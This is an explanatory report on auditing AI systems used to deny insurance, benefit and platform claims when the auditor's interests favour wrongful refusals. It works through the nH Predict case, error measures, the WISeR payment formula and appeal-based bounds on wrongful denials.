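# Bias audits of AI systems whose errors profit the party running the audit

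## What a bias audit is and why the auditor's interests matter

A bias audit of an AI system checks whether the system's mistakes fall more heavily on one group of people than on another. The auditor takes a set of decisions, works out which were wrong, and compares the errors across groups, such as by sex, age or race. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines an audit as an evaluation of performance against expected behaviour, and draws on much older auditing practices in finance, environmental protection and health care. Insurers, benefit agencies and online platforms now use AI to refuse claims, flag suspected fraud and reject appeals. An organisation that uses a system in this way is its deployer. A wrong refusal often saves the deployer money, and the deployer usually also runs the audit or hires the firm that does.

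### One refused claim

In June 2019, Frances Walter, aged 85, was in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Ross and Herman (2023) reconstructed her case for the health news outlet STAT. Walter had a Medicare Advantage plan, the privately run alternative to Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had contracted with NaviHealth to manage nursing home care. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates a patient's length of stay by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million earlier patients. It estimated 16.6 days for Walter.

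Two days before the refusal, a NaviHealth medical director signed off on it, citing the 16.6-day figure and asserting that Walter had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's coverage criteria. The insurer stopped paying on day 17. Medical notes from that month recorded her pain at the top of the scale, and she could not dress, reach the bathroom or push a walker without help.

NaviHealth told STAT that it uses the tool only as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to make coverage determinations. Internal documents that Ross and Herman later obtained are hard to reconcile with that answer. For 2023 the company set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and former case managers said they could lose their jobs for missing it. The target came four years after Walter's refusal, so it doesn't show how her medical director reasoned,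 but it does mean that a human signature may be weak evidence of independent human judgement. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler version of the problem, in which a reviewer may start with a preconceived idea of the right answer because an AI tool assembled the evidence and wrote the summary. Auditors will often see such signatures, because Medicare Advantage plans must have a health professional review any denial based on medical necessity, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) also lists seven states that passed laws this year on the principle that an algorithm should not make the final decision on a denial.

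A Medicare patient can appeal first to the insurer, then to an outside reviewer called a quality improvement organization, then to a judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court. More than a year passed before a judge called the decision on Walter "at best, speculative" and ruled that she was owed thousands of dollars for over three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

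Other patients lose their appeals. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes a patient named Sullivan, who lost two appeals and then a hearing before a judge, even though the insurer sent nobody to the hearing. Unless a later stage reverses that ruling, an audit that judges refusals by appeal rulings has to count the insurer's refusal as correct. Individual cases can't show how common wrong refusals are or which patients they affect. When Ross and Herman wrote, NaviHealth had published no study of how nH Predict performed in practice and had kept any internal tests private.

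### Counting the errors

A false denial is a refusal of something to which the rules entitled the person. A false approval is an approval of something to which they did not. Take an invented insurer with 100 claims, half from each of two groups:

| | Valid, approved | Valid, refused (false denial) | Not valid, approved (false approval) | Not valid, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 38 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
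| Group B | 32 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Both | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The false denial rate is the share of valid claims that the insurer refuses, here 10 of 80, or 12.5%. The wrongful share of denials is the share of refused claims that were valid, here 10 of 20, or 50%. Because both figures describe the same ten people, an insurer can truthfully quote 12.5% while a critic quotes 50%, so a reader of an audit has to check which total the auditor divided by.

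A third measure, the denial-rate gap, is the difference between two groups' refusal rates, whether or not the refusals were right. Technical papers call it the demographic parity gap. Here it is zero, since the insurer refuses ten of 50 claims in each group. Yet the false denial rate is 5% in group A and 20% in group B. A valid claim is therefore four times as likely to be refused in group B, and this is the kind of bias that matters for these audits. There can also be a gap without any wrongful refusals, if group B submits more invalid claims and the insurer refuses exactly the invalid claims.

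The gap is practical because it needs only the decisions and each person's group. The other two measures require someone to establish which claims were valid. Insurers report using both kinds of measure. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, summarises a survey of 93 health insurers by regulators in 16 US states. The bias tests that companies named include demographic parity and equalized odds, which compares error rates between groups.

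Algorithms can make unequal errors without anyone intending it. KFF describes research on algorithms that used the cost of a patient's past care to estimate medical need. Black patients often had lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithms underestimated how ill they were.

The same arithmetic applies in three settings. In health insurance, AI helps with reviews before, during and after treatment, and a six-state pilot called WISeR is testing it in traditional Medicare. In Humphreys's survey, 52 companies reported using or planning to use AI to approve treatment requests for individual plans, and only 9 to deny them. But a tool that only approves requests still determines which ones get closer scrutiny. Benefit agencies use models to score claimants for likely fraud, and when a flag stops payments to someone who met the rules, the effect is a false denial. On online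 platforms, a false denial occurs when a user appeals the removal of a post or the suspension of an account and the system rejects the appeal even though the platform's rules support it.

### Four kinds of audit

This report classifies audits by who chooses the auditor and who pays. In a self-audit, the deployer's own staff do the work. In a commissioned audit, the deployer picks and pays an outside firm. In an assigned audit, the auditor is also an outsider, but the deployer neither chooses nor directly pays it. In an adversarial audit, journalists, researchers, campaigners or opposing parties in court examine the system without the deployer's consent. The class actions against UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna, which the law review note *AI-Generated Denials* describes, could make adversarial audits possible, though KFF reported in May 2026 that such cases were still moving through the courts.

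| Audit | Access to data and model | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | Full or nearly full, as part of the job | The deployer |
| Commissioned | Whatever the contract grants | The deployer, usually through confidentiality terms |
| Assigned | Whatever the appointing body can compel | The appointing body, under the scheme's rules |
| Adversarial | None by right; the auditor collects outputs from outside or seeks records through a court | The auditor |

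In all four, the deployer holds the data, and either it or its supplier holds the model. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) shows how much this matters in practice. The field scan identified 438 people and 189 organisations in or near AI auditing, surveyed 152 respondents and interviewed ten leading figures. No in-house auditors reported lacking necessary access to data or to the technical side of the system, compared with 58% of hired contractors and 50% of auditors with no tie to the company. The groups (12 in-house auditors, 16 contractors and 11 outsiders) are too small to show whether contractors or outsiders lack access more often, but the gap between in-house auditors and the other two groups is harder to dismiss.

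Outsiders, however, have the advantage in publishing results. About 30% of in-house and hired auditors could disclose their results half the time or less, while half of the outsiders always disclosed. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, only four supplied any results. Access also didn't guarantee influence, since 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the company never made. The scan has no separate figures for assigned audits.

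Most of the literature sorts audits into first-, second- and third-party. A first-party audit is always a company's audit of itself, but definitions of the other two differ. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* a second-party auditor is a contractor, and a third-party auditor has no contract with the company. For Raji and colleagues, a second-party audit is a customer's audit of a supplier, done by the customer or someone it hires. Their third-party auditor can be an organisation that the company itself engaged, as when Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess its entry into Myanmar. An audit that a company commissions can therefore be second-party in one paper and third-party in the other. *Who Audits the Auditors?* counts New York City's hiring-tool law as a mandate for third-party audits, whereas Raji and colleagues object that the city's proposal never made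 clear who selects the auditor. The label "independent" is also ambiguous, since companies sometimes apply it to in-house audit teams that have some distance from the product teams, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out.

Raji and colleagues advise judging an audit by how it is arranged rather than by what it is called. They argue that a third-party audit may function no differently from a first-party one if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and has few duties afterwards. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, turn this into a scale for audits of AI agents. Self-review scores 0, a second team in the same reporting line scores 1, an outside firm that the audited company pays scores 2, and an auditor that another party appoints and pays, with enforceable access, scores 3. They note that most third-party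 audits of algorithms score 2. Audits in some areas may score lower. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI built into larger systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor.

### Conflict of interest

An auditor has a conflict of interest when their pay, job or next contract depends on a party that gains from a particular result. The conflict exists from the day the contract is signed, however scrupulous the auditor is, so pointing it out does not accuse anyone of misconduct.

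An auditor's interests can also bias results without any dishonesty. Raji and colleagues cite research on car emissions tests, which found that owners were less likely to return to stations that had failed their vehicles. Even if every tester is sincere, stricter testers will lose customers to more lenient ones, and tests will become more lenient on average. Familiarity may have a similar effect. Raji and colleagues also cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before.

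In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, a fault reaches the reader only if the auditor catches it and then reports it, and the auditor's interests affect the second step. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that the chance of reporting is 60% for an internal team, 90% for an outside firm that the company pays, and 100% for an auditor that another party appoints. The last figure is generous. Separating the two steps is useful because it shows that a more skilled auditor doesn't help when findings go unreported.

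The usual remedies target the auditor's ties to the client, since those ties are the source of the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists public registers of interests, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditor and client, limits on selling the client other services, and disclosure of financial links. These measures are already standard in finance, and they apply to all auditors regardless of character.

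### What insiders and outsiders each bring

One argument for letting deployers audit themselves is that their staff know what each field in a claims record means, when a coverage rule changed and where the model's output enters the decision. They can also get a fault fixed without a lawsuit. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, a case that *Who Audits the Auditors?* offers as a rare public example. Deployers also have some incentive not to hide errors, since refusing valid claims risks litigation and bad publicity. Mello and colleagues describe insurers' incentives around AI as conflicting.

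Insiders notice things that nobody else could. In 2021, NaviHealth staff saw that patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics were losing coverage, and they complained in internal messages that Ross and Herman later obtained. A supervisor told them to keep documenting their cases and said that some poor decisions were inevitable given the volume of cases. The staff had the knowledge an audit needs but no authority to act on it.

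Self-testing already appears to be common. In Humphreys's survey, 63 insurers said they test algorithmic outcomes for bias and 21 said they do not. These answers are self-reported and do not include the results of the tests.

One reason to use outside auditors is that a deployer often wants a report that finds no problems, and an outsider it does not pay has no reason to want one. An internal audit lead at a social media company told the field scan's interviewers why firms prefer not to look: "we're going to find a problem, then we're gonna have to fix it". Raji and colleagues add that in-house reviews tend to follow the worries of regulators and customers. A company that sells policing software listens to the police, but the people they stop are not its customers. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) observes that outside auditors often represent those people.

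Their strongest example is the US standards institute NIST, a public body with no product to defend. NIST had tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after outside researchers published an audit called Gender Shades, and it then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. So a lack of financial interest was not enough to get these differences measured, because someone also had to care about the question.

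Outsiders have interests of their own. A newspaper gains more from a scandal than from a clean result, and a claimant's lawyer has the job of looking for fault. These interests at least encourage them to look for problems, and publication lets others check their work. Their main weakness is a lack of evidence, because companies have shut them out of systems and taken legal action to stop them gathering data. Official appointment does not solve this by itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale scores an audit no higher than its weakest part, so even a regulator's own auditor gets 0 if the only evidence is the system's account of itself.

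## Work out who gains from each kind of error

Contracts, fee schedules, bonus rules and budgets can show an auditor which errors make the deployer money, before the auditor requests any claims records. Outsiders can sometimes obtain these documents even when they can't get access to the model. For each party involved in the decision, the auditor works out how a false denial would affect its income, and how a false approval would. This shows which errors the deployer has least reason to look for and where to concentrate the re-review, in which qualified people with no stake in the outcome decide a sample of past cases afresh.

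### The expected gain from one false denial

The deployer's expected gain from refusing one valid claim is:

expected gain = (amount saved × chance the refusal stands) − handling costs − expected penalties − expected reputation costs

A refusal stands unless the claimant appeals and wins. The chance that it stands is therefore 1 minus the product of the share of refused claimants who appeal and the share of appeals that succeed.

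Take an invented insurer that refuses a valid claim worth $5,000. Issuing the refusal costs $100, and processing an appeal costs another $400. Appeals succeed 80% of the time, and each reversal brings a $2,000 penalty. The insurer puts the damage to its reputation at $50 per refusal. Only the share of people who appeal varies:

| Share who appeal | Chance the refusal stands | Expected saving | Expected costs | Expected gain |
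|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.2% | $4,960 | $170 | $4,790 |
| 10% | 92% | $4,600 | $350 | $4,250 |
| 50% | 60% | $3,000 | $1,150 | $1,850 |
| 100% | 20% | $1,000 | $2,150 | −$1,150 |

The insurer loses money on a false denial only when more than about 81% of claimants appeal. When 1% appeal, changing the other figures has little effect on the insurer's gain. Halving the success rate of appeals, from 80% to 40%, adds just $28 to the gain, and the penalty for each reversal would have to rise from $2,000 to about $600,000 to eliminate it. A regulator would do better to penalise errors found by somebody other than the claimant. If it re-reviewed a random tenth of refusals and caught every false denial among them, an extra penalty of about $48,000 per error would be enough to wipe out the gain.

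The organisation that refuses a claim doesn't always keep the money saved. A Medicare Advantage plan receives a fixed sum per member and keeps what it doesn't spend, although federal rules make it return money if it spends less than 85% of its revenue on care and quality improvement. Many large US employers pay for their staff's care themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. In that case the employer keeps the saving, and the insurer gains only if its contract rewards lower spending. An insurer can also gain by delaying payment. Frances Walter's insurer held her money for more than a year before a judge ordered it to pay.

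A false approval costs the deployer the whole claim, and no claimant will appeal against one. The deployer therefore has good reason to look for false approvals but little financial reason to look for false denials.

### How WISeR pays for refusals

Few deployers publish the figures needed for this calculation. An exception is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot in traditional Medicare, for which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has published the whole pay formula. The pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. In each state a private technology company (the vendor) uses AI to help review requests for services such as steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. The vendors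 make the decisions, so they count as deployers in an audit.

A provider can ask the vendor for approval before treating the patient, which is called prior authorization. Alternatively, it can treat first and let the vendor review the claim before Medicare pays. CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* gives the vendor's fee for refusing a prior authorization request:

fee = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

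The regional benchmark is the average Medicare pays for a visit involving that service in that state, excluding the patient's share. The discount removes savings that Medicare was already making. It equals the share of 2025 claims for the service in that state that Medicare's ordinary contractors refused as medically unnecessary. The 25% payment rate is the same for every service and place. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the vendor's score for the quarter.

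KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) reports that Medicare paid an average of $17,200 per visit for stimulator services in 2024, a figure that can stand in for the benchmark. With an assumed discount of 5%, the benchmark falls to $16,340, a quarter of which is $4,085. A vendor that denies the request collects the full $4,085 if it is in the top quality band, $3,881 in the middle band and $3,677 in the bottom band, while a vendor that approves it collects nothing.

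An auditor who used the 2024 average of $21,200 per visit for skin substitutes would badly overstate the vendor's financial interest in refusing them. CMS recalculates past payments at current prices, and in January 2026 it introduced a fixed rate that it expects to cut spending on these products by nearly 90%.

This way of paying reviewers is new to traditional Medicare. In a legal opinion in May comparing it with the existing system, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, noted that CMS pays its ordinary contractors for what their reviews cost, so they earn the same whether they approve or refuse (GAO, 2026).

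### Testing the safeguards

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that several features of the scheme discourage wrongful refusals. Each feature changes a different term in the expected-gain sum, and some change it very little.

The quality multiplier is the weakest deterrent. CMS scores vendors on measures that include accuracy and timeliness, and a score of 85% or more earns the full fee. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained internal records through a lawsuit and pointed out that a low score cuts payments by only 5 to 10%. A vendor with 1,000 refusals that qualify for the $4,085 fee could make up for a fall from the top band to the bottom with 112 more qualifying refusals. CMS can also impose harsher penalties, such as withholding payment, demanding a corrective action plan or expelling a vendor. Those could outweigh any fee, but only if CMS's own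 audits find the errors.

A licensed clinician must also approve every refusal, but the clinician works for the vendor, so this is a check on the software more than on the company. Vendors can also refuse requests because of technical errors or missing paperwork. The guide's payment criteria don't separate these refusals from others, although the shorter methodology document ties payment to requests that fail Medicare's coverage criteria. An auditor should ask CMS whether these refusals count towards payment, because a patient refused over a missing form may well have been entitled to the care.

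The rule of one payment per patient is a stronger safeguard. A provider can resubmit a refused request as often as it likes, and the vendor must review each resubmission without earning another fee. If the vendor approves a request resubmitted within 120 days, it loses the fee for the first refusal, so it has a reason to get clear cases right the first time. After 120 days, the vendor keeps its first fee even if it approves a later request. CMS also treats that later request as a new one, so a second refusal can earn a second fee.

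The clawback takes back the fee when an appeal succeeds, but appeals are hard to start. Nobody can appeal a refused prior authorization directly. The provider must first perform the service and bill Medicare, which automatically rejects the claim, and only that rejection can be appealed. Before treating the patient, the physician must also give written notice that Medicare may not pay, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Someone therefore has to risk the price of a treatment such as a nerve stimulator in order to appeal. Providers who treat first and submit to review afterwards can appeal immediately, but they have taken the same risk.

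Even when an appeal succeeds, the clawback takes back only the fee. The vendor is left with just its handling costs, about where it would have been had it approved the request. To deter false denials, a reversal would have to leave the vendor worse off than an approval.

To apply the formula to these rules, suppose that when a vendor wrongly refuses a stimulator, 30% of providers get the decision changed through resubmission within 120 days and 2% treat the patient anyway and win on appeal. The refusal then stands 68% of the time, so the vendor's expected share of the $4,085 fee is about $2,780. After subtracting $200 for extra handling, the false denial is worth about $2,580 to the vendor. Doubling successful appeals to 4% would lower that by only $82, while doubling successful resubmissions to 60% would lower it by about $1,230. The percentages are invented, but they suggest that an auditor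 of WISeR should ask for the resubmission data before the appeals data.

Refusals also benefit the vendor by keeping providers under review. Providers can become exempt if they submit at least ten requests and at least 90% are approved. The vendor decides those requests, and it earns no prior authorization fees from exempt providers. If a provider submits ten requests, two refusals are enough to keep it under review. An auditor can test whether this incentive affects decisions by checking whether refusals become more common among providers close to the threshold.

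### The pilot's record so far

Records that EFF published in September 2026 show that two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix Health in Washington, one of the pilot's vendors, refused more requests than it approved. These numbers are high for a programme that Medicare describes as aimed at a narrow set of services, but they include correct refusals as well as wrong ones, and a service prone to overuse ought to have a high refusal rate. Resubmissions may also have reversed some of the refusals.

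Approval figures need as much care. In the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Model* (2026), a joint presentation with the Ohio vendor Innovaccer, the company reports approving about 80% of cases. It also reports dismissing 22% of the 45,000 cases logged since May and waiting for records on another 15%, so the 80% must refer only to the cases it decided, which would mean it refused roughly 5,700. An auditor can learn even less about Innovaccer's software from its earlier approvals, because a month before the launch the company warned CMS that the system was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the system was ready.

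CMS noticed problems early. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. On 6 February it told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. It told Zyter, in Arizona, that it had learned providers and patients there had received no decision letters. It threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments because an online portal was still not working. Genzeon accepted full responsibility, while Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start.

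Most of these complaints concern speed and paperwork, which CMS can check without reopening a medical file. Only the 17 March letter to Virtix addressed the content of decisions, citing "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the programme's guidance. *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reported that CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan and again gave missed deadlines as the reason.

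Delays can harm patients as much as refusals do. Hanson cites a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. An audit that compares only final decisions would miss these delays, so auditors should also record how long each group of patients waited.

*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the best evidence on the pilot's overall effect, a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal JAMA. Spinal steroid injections fell by 7% in the six pilot states while they rose by 14% elsewhere. Use of other services under review fell by 22%, compared with 4% elsewhere. Services that CMS had planned to include but then left out showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the reviews caused the drop. The effect faded in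 the second quarter. Use would fall whether the reviews screened out wasteful care or wrongly denied needed care, and the researchers could not tell whether the care that patients missed was wasteful.

None of these sources breaks refusals down by patients' race, sex or disability. EFF asked CMS for any bias tests of the vendors' technology. EFF's list of the records released so far mentions none, but CMS is still releasing documents.

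In its May opinion, GAO concluded that the notice creating WISeR was a rule, which CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. The opinion covers only procedure, not the accuracy of the refusals. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on spending federal money on the pilot, but the bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. Congress instead passed a stopgap spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, and its replacement could include the ban.

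### What providers gain from false approvals

CMS's case for the pilot starts with providers' opposing incentive. Traditional Medicare pays providers for each service, so they earn the same whether or not the patient needs the procedure. CMS argues that most providers put patients first but that some bill for expensive items, such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulators, that fail the coverage rules and may not help the patient. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, Yaver (2026), a critic of the pilot, also sets out the argument that paying for each service can encourage unnecessary ordering.

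KFF's figures partly support this. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and federal inspectors reported unusual billing and several cases of fraud. Ordinary checks catch little of this, since less than 1% of Medicare claims are reviewed manually, according to a 2016 report that GAO cites. But most of the increase came from higher prices, which prior authorization can't reduce.

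| Party | If the vendor wrongly refuses | If the vendor wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Earns up to a quarter of the benchmark, if the refusal stands | Earns nothing, and an audit may lower its quality score |
| Medicare | Saves the rest of the cost | Pays for a service outside its rules |
| Provider | Loses its payment or spends time resubmitting | Earns its payment |
| Patient | Waits, pays or goes without care | Has a procedure with risks and perhaps no benefit |

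The table also helps the auditor choose reviewers. Providers lose money when a request is refused, which gives them a reason to call the refusal wrong, so a re-review panel should exclude the doctors who asked for the service as well as the vendor's clinicians. The provider's interest doesn't cancel out the vendor's. Even if providers submit many doubtful requests and the vendor correctly refuses them all, the vendor can still profit from refusing valid ones. The correct refusals do nothing for patients with valid requests.

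### Medicare's earlier experiment with paying by results

Between 2005 and 2008, Medicare tested contingency fees for recovery audit contractors, companies that searched claims it had already paid and kept a percentage of the improper payments they found. CMS's 2008 evaluation credited them with correcting about $1.03 billion. Of that, 96% was overpayments, which providers had to return, and only 4% was underpayments, which Medicare owed to providers. At first, CMS paid a fee only for overpayments. The fee may not explain the imbalance, because providers are more likely to overcharge than to undercharge, but the contractors had little reason to find out whether it did.

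Under the clawback in that trial, a contractor had to return its fee only if the provider won at the first stage of appeal. When the programme became permanent and national, CMS extended the clawback to every stage. Fees were then about 9 to 12.5% of the amount recovered, around half of WISeR's rate or less.

The health department's inspector general examined the contractors' work for 2010 and 2011 and found that providers appealed only 6% of the overpayments the contractors identified. Providers won 44% of those appeals, so fewer than 3% of the findings were reversed. Appeals were this rare even though hospitals have billing departments and lawyers, which make them far better equipped to appeal than a patient in a nursing home. We can't assume that 44% of the unchallenged findings were also wrong, because providers presumably appealed their strongest cases.

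Hospitals later appealed so much more often that hundreds of thousands of cases piled up before Medicare's judges. In 2014 CMS offered hospitals 68% of the disputed amount to drop their appeals over short inpatient stays. It also announced new contract terms, under which contractors would wait for their fee until the second stage of appeal ended and would have to keep first-stage reversals below 10%. Holding back the fee makes a contractor share the cost of delay. WISeR holds back payment for at least 120 days after each quarter, but CMS may advance half of a vendor's projected fees before the resubmission period ends.

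WISeR's mistakes can stop a patient's treatment, whereas recovery auditors worked after treatment, so their mistakes only cost hospitals money. But WISeR's 120-day resubmission rule offers a cheaper remedy than any hospitals had against the recovery auditors.

### Benefit agencies

A public agency can have a financial incentive to refuse claims, even though it has no shareholders and its staff don't usually earn more for refusing them. The incentive can come from recovered debts, penalties and savings that the government has already written into its budget.

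In SNAP, the US food assistance programme, the federal government has traditionally paid for all the benefits, so a state saves little of its own money by refusing a claimant. But when a state recovers an overpayment, it keeps 35% if it has classed the case as fraud, 20% if the household made an honest mistake, and nothing if the agency was at fault. An audit of a fraud-detection model should therefore check whether each case was classed correctly, as well as whether the money was owed. A model that finds genuine overpayments but classes honest mistakes as fraud could pass an audit that checked only the debt.

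Penalties can increase what an agency gains from a false accusation of fraud. Federal law requires states to charge claimants a penalty of at least 15% of any unemployment benefits they obtained by fraud. Michigan's unemployment agency, whose automated system wrongly accused thousands of people, could charge a penalty of four times the disputed sum. The auditor should find out which account receives the penalties and whether that account funds the agency's running costs.

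Budgeted savings give an agency a stake in refusing claims even when nobody collects a fee. When a government announces that a new system will save a certain amount, it often cuts the agency's budget or spends the money elsewhere before the system has examined any cases. Each refusal that officials reverse then leaves a shortfall that somebody has to explain. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, entered the national budget as a saving in this way. The original business case is the relevant document for an auditor, who can check whether its forecast assumed any reversals.

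Rules meant to prevent errors can also favour refusals. SNAP measures states on a payment error rate, which counts households that received too much or too little. Wrongful refusals of whole applications fall under a separate measure that carries no financial penalty. From the 2028 fiscal year, most states with an error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. A state unsure about an applicant's income would then risk losing money if it approved the wrong amount, but not if it wrongly refused the application.

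### Platforms and Content ID

When a platform profits from rejecting appeals, the gain usually comes from not having to read them. Suppose a human review costs $2 and an automatic rejection costs almost nothing. Suppose also that one appeal in ten is valid, one in twenty wrongly rejected users leaves, and each user who leaves would have earned the platform $10. The platform then expects to lose five cents and save about $2 for every appeal it rejects unread. These numbers are invented, but users would have to be worth much more, or a regulator would have to intervene, to change the result. Accounts that sell goods or attract large audiences are worth more, so an auditor should check whether they get better reviews than other accounts.

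YouTube's copyright system, Content ID, leaves the decision to the rights holder, which has a more direct interest in the outcome. Rights holders supply copies of their music or video, and the software compares them with what users upload. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, track its audience or take its advertising income. An uploader can dispute the claim, for example because they hold a licence or the match is a mistake, but the dispute goes first to the rights holder that made the claim.

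The rights holder has 30 days to release the claim or uphold it. If it upholds the claim, an eligible uploader can appeal, and the same rights holder then has seven days to release the claim or file a formal legal request to remove the video. A removal puts a copyright strike on the uploader's account, and three strikes can lead to the account's closure. The uploader can respond with a legal counter-notice, after which the rights holder must go to court to keep the video down. An uploader therefore has to risk the account before anyone other than the claimant has to decide the dispute. YouTube takes its share of the advertising income whoever wins, so it has little at stake in any one dispute, and it saves the expense of judging millions of them.

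YouTube published its first Copyright Transparency Report in 2021, covering the first half of that year. Rights holders made about 722 million claims through Content ID, more than 99% of them automatically. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million claims, fewer than 1%, and won 60% of those disputes. That comes to about 2.2 million withdrawn claims, or about 0.3% of the total.

The 60% is striking given that the rights holders made the decisions, though some of it may reflect neglect, since a claim also lapses if the rights holder doesn't answer in time. It can't be used as an error rate for all 722 million claims, because the people who dispute are likely to be those with the best case. The other 40% of disputes are a better place to begin a re-review, because in most of them only the party collecting the advertising income had examined the uploader's argument.

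## Measure wrongful denials when few people appeal

A deployer's records rarely include the number of refusals that were wrong, which is the figure an auditor most needs. An insurer's file on a claim usually contains the request, the supporting documents, the decision and the stated reason. It doesn't mark a refusal as a mistake, because staff who noticed the mistake would normally have approved the claim. Comparing the AI system's output with these past decisions only measures how often the two agree, so a system that reproduced every decision, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

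An auditor can better estimate wrongful denials by using the appeals record, since at least some denials have already had a second review, or by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of denials. The appeals record is cheap to use but covers only people who appealed. Re-examining a sample is slower and more expensive, but it can also cover people who never appealed.

### The appeals record in Medicare Advantage

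In June 2026, HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, published two studies of appeals. They cover requests that 19 Medicare Advantage parent companies handled in June 2024. Those companies have about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of long-term care clinicians.

The first study, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The companies refused 12% of them. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of those refusals, and the companies reversed 95% of the appealed refusals.

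Refusal rates ranged from 0.4% at one insurer to 23% at another. NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary whose algorithm projected Frances Walter's nursing home stay, handled half of the requests. It refused 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, reversed 99.7% of the skilled nursing refusals that its members appealed, according to a July letter to the company from two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026).

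Patients who appealed refusals of more expensive care won much less often. HHS OIG's companion study, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that insurers reversed 43% of appealed refusals for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which treat people recovering from strokes and similar conditions, and 36% for long-term care hospitals, which take patients with several serious illnesses. The rehabilitation figure ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers. This spread suggests that insurers applied different standards to the first decision or the appeal, although their patients may also have differed.

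### What the appeals record can prove

Take 1,000 skilled nursing refusals. Patients or providers appeal 180 of them, and the insurer reverses 171 and upholds nine. Nobody looks again at the other 820. If all 820 were correct, then 171 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, or 17%. If all 820 were wrong, the total is 991, or 99%. Where *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal and *o* is the overturn rate:

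lowest wrongful share of denials = a × o

highest wrongful share of denials = a × o + (1 − a)

The two limits are always 1 − a apart. A higher overturn rate raises both equally, so only more appeals or a re-review can narrow the range. Between 2014 and 2016, Medicare Advantage members appealed 1% of refusals, and insurers reversed 75% of those appealed, according to the Commonwealth Fund. The wrongful share could have been anywhere from 0.75% to 99.75%. Uploaders disputed so few of YouTube's Content ID claims that the wrongful share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.8%.

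KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives refusal and appeal rates for all three kinds of facility, so the limits can be worked out for each:

| | Skilled nursing | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Refusals appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appealed refusals reversed | 95% | 43% | 36% |
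| Wrongful share of denials | 17–99% | 13–82% | 13–77% |
| False denial rate | 2–12% | 14–49% | 19–59% |

The last row assumes that every approved request was valid. If some weren't, both ends of each range would be higher.

Unless insurers approved many invalid skilled nursing requests, patients who qualified for rehabilitation were more likely to be denied than patients who qualified for skilled nursing. The chance was at least 14% for rehabilitation and at most about 12% for skilled nursing, where insurers approve most requests. An auditor who ranked these services by overturn rate would instead start with skilled nursing, where 95% of appealed denials were overturned.

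### When a reversal doesn't mean the refusal was wrong

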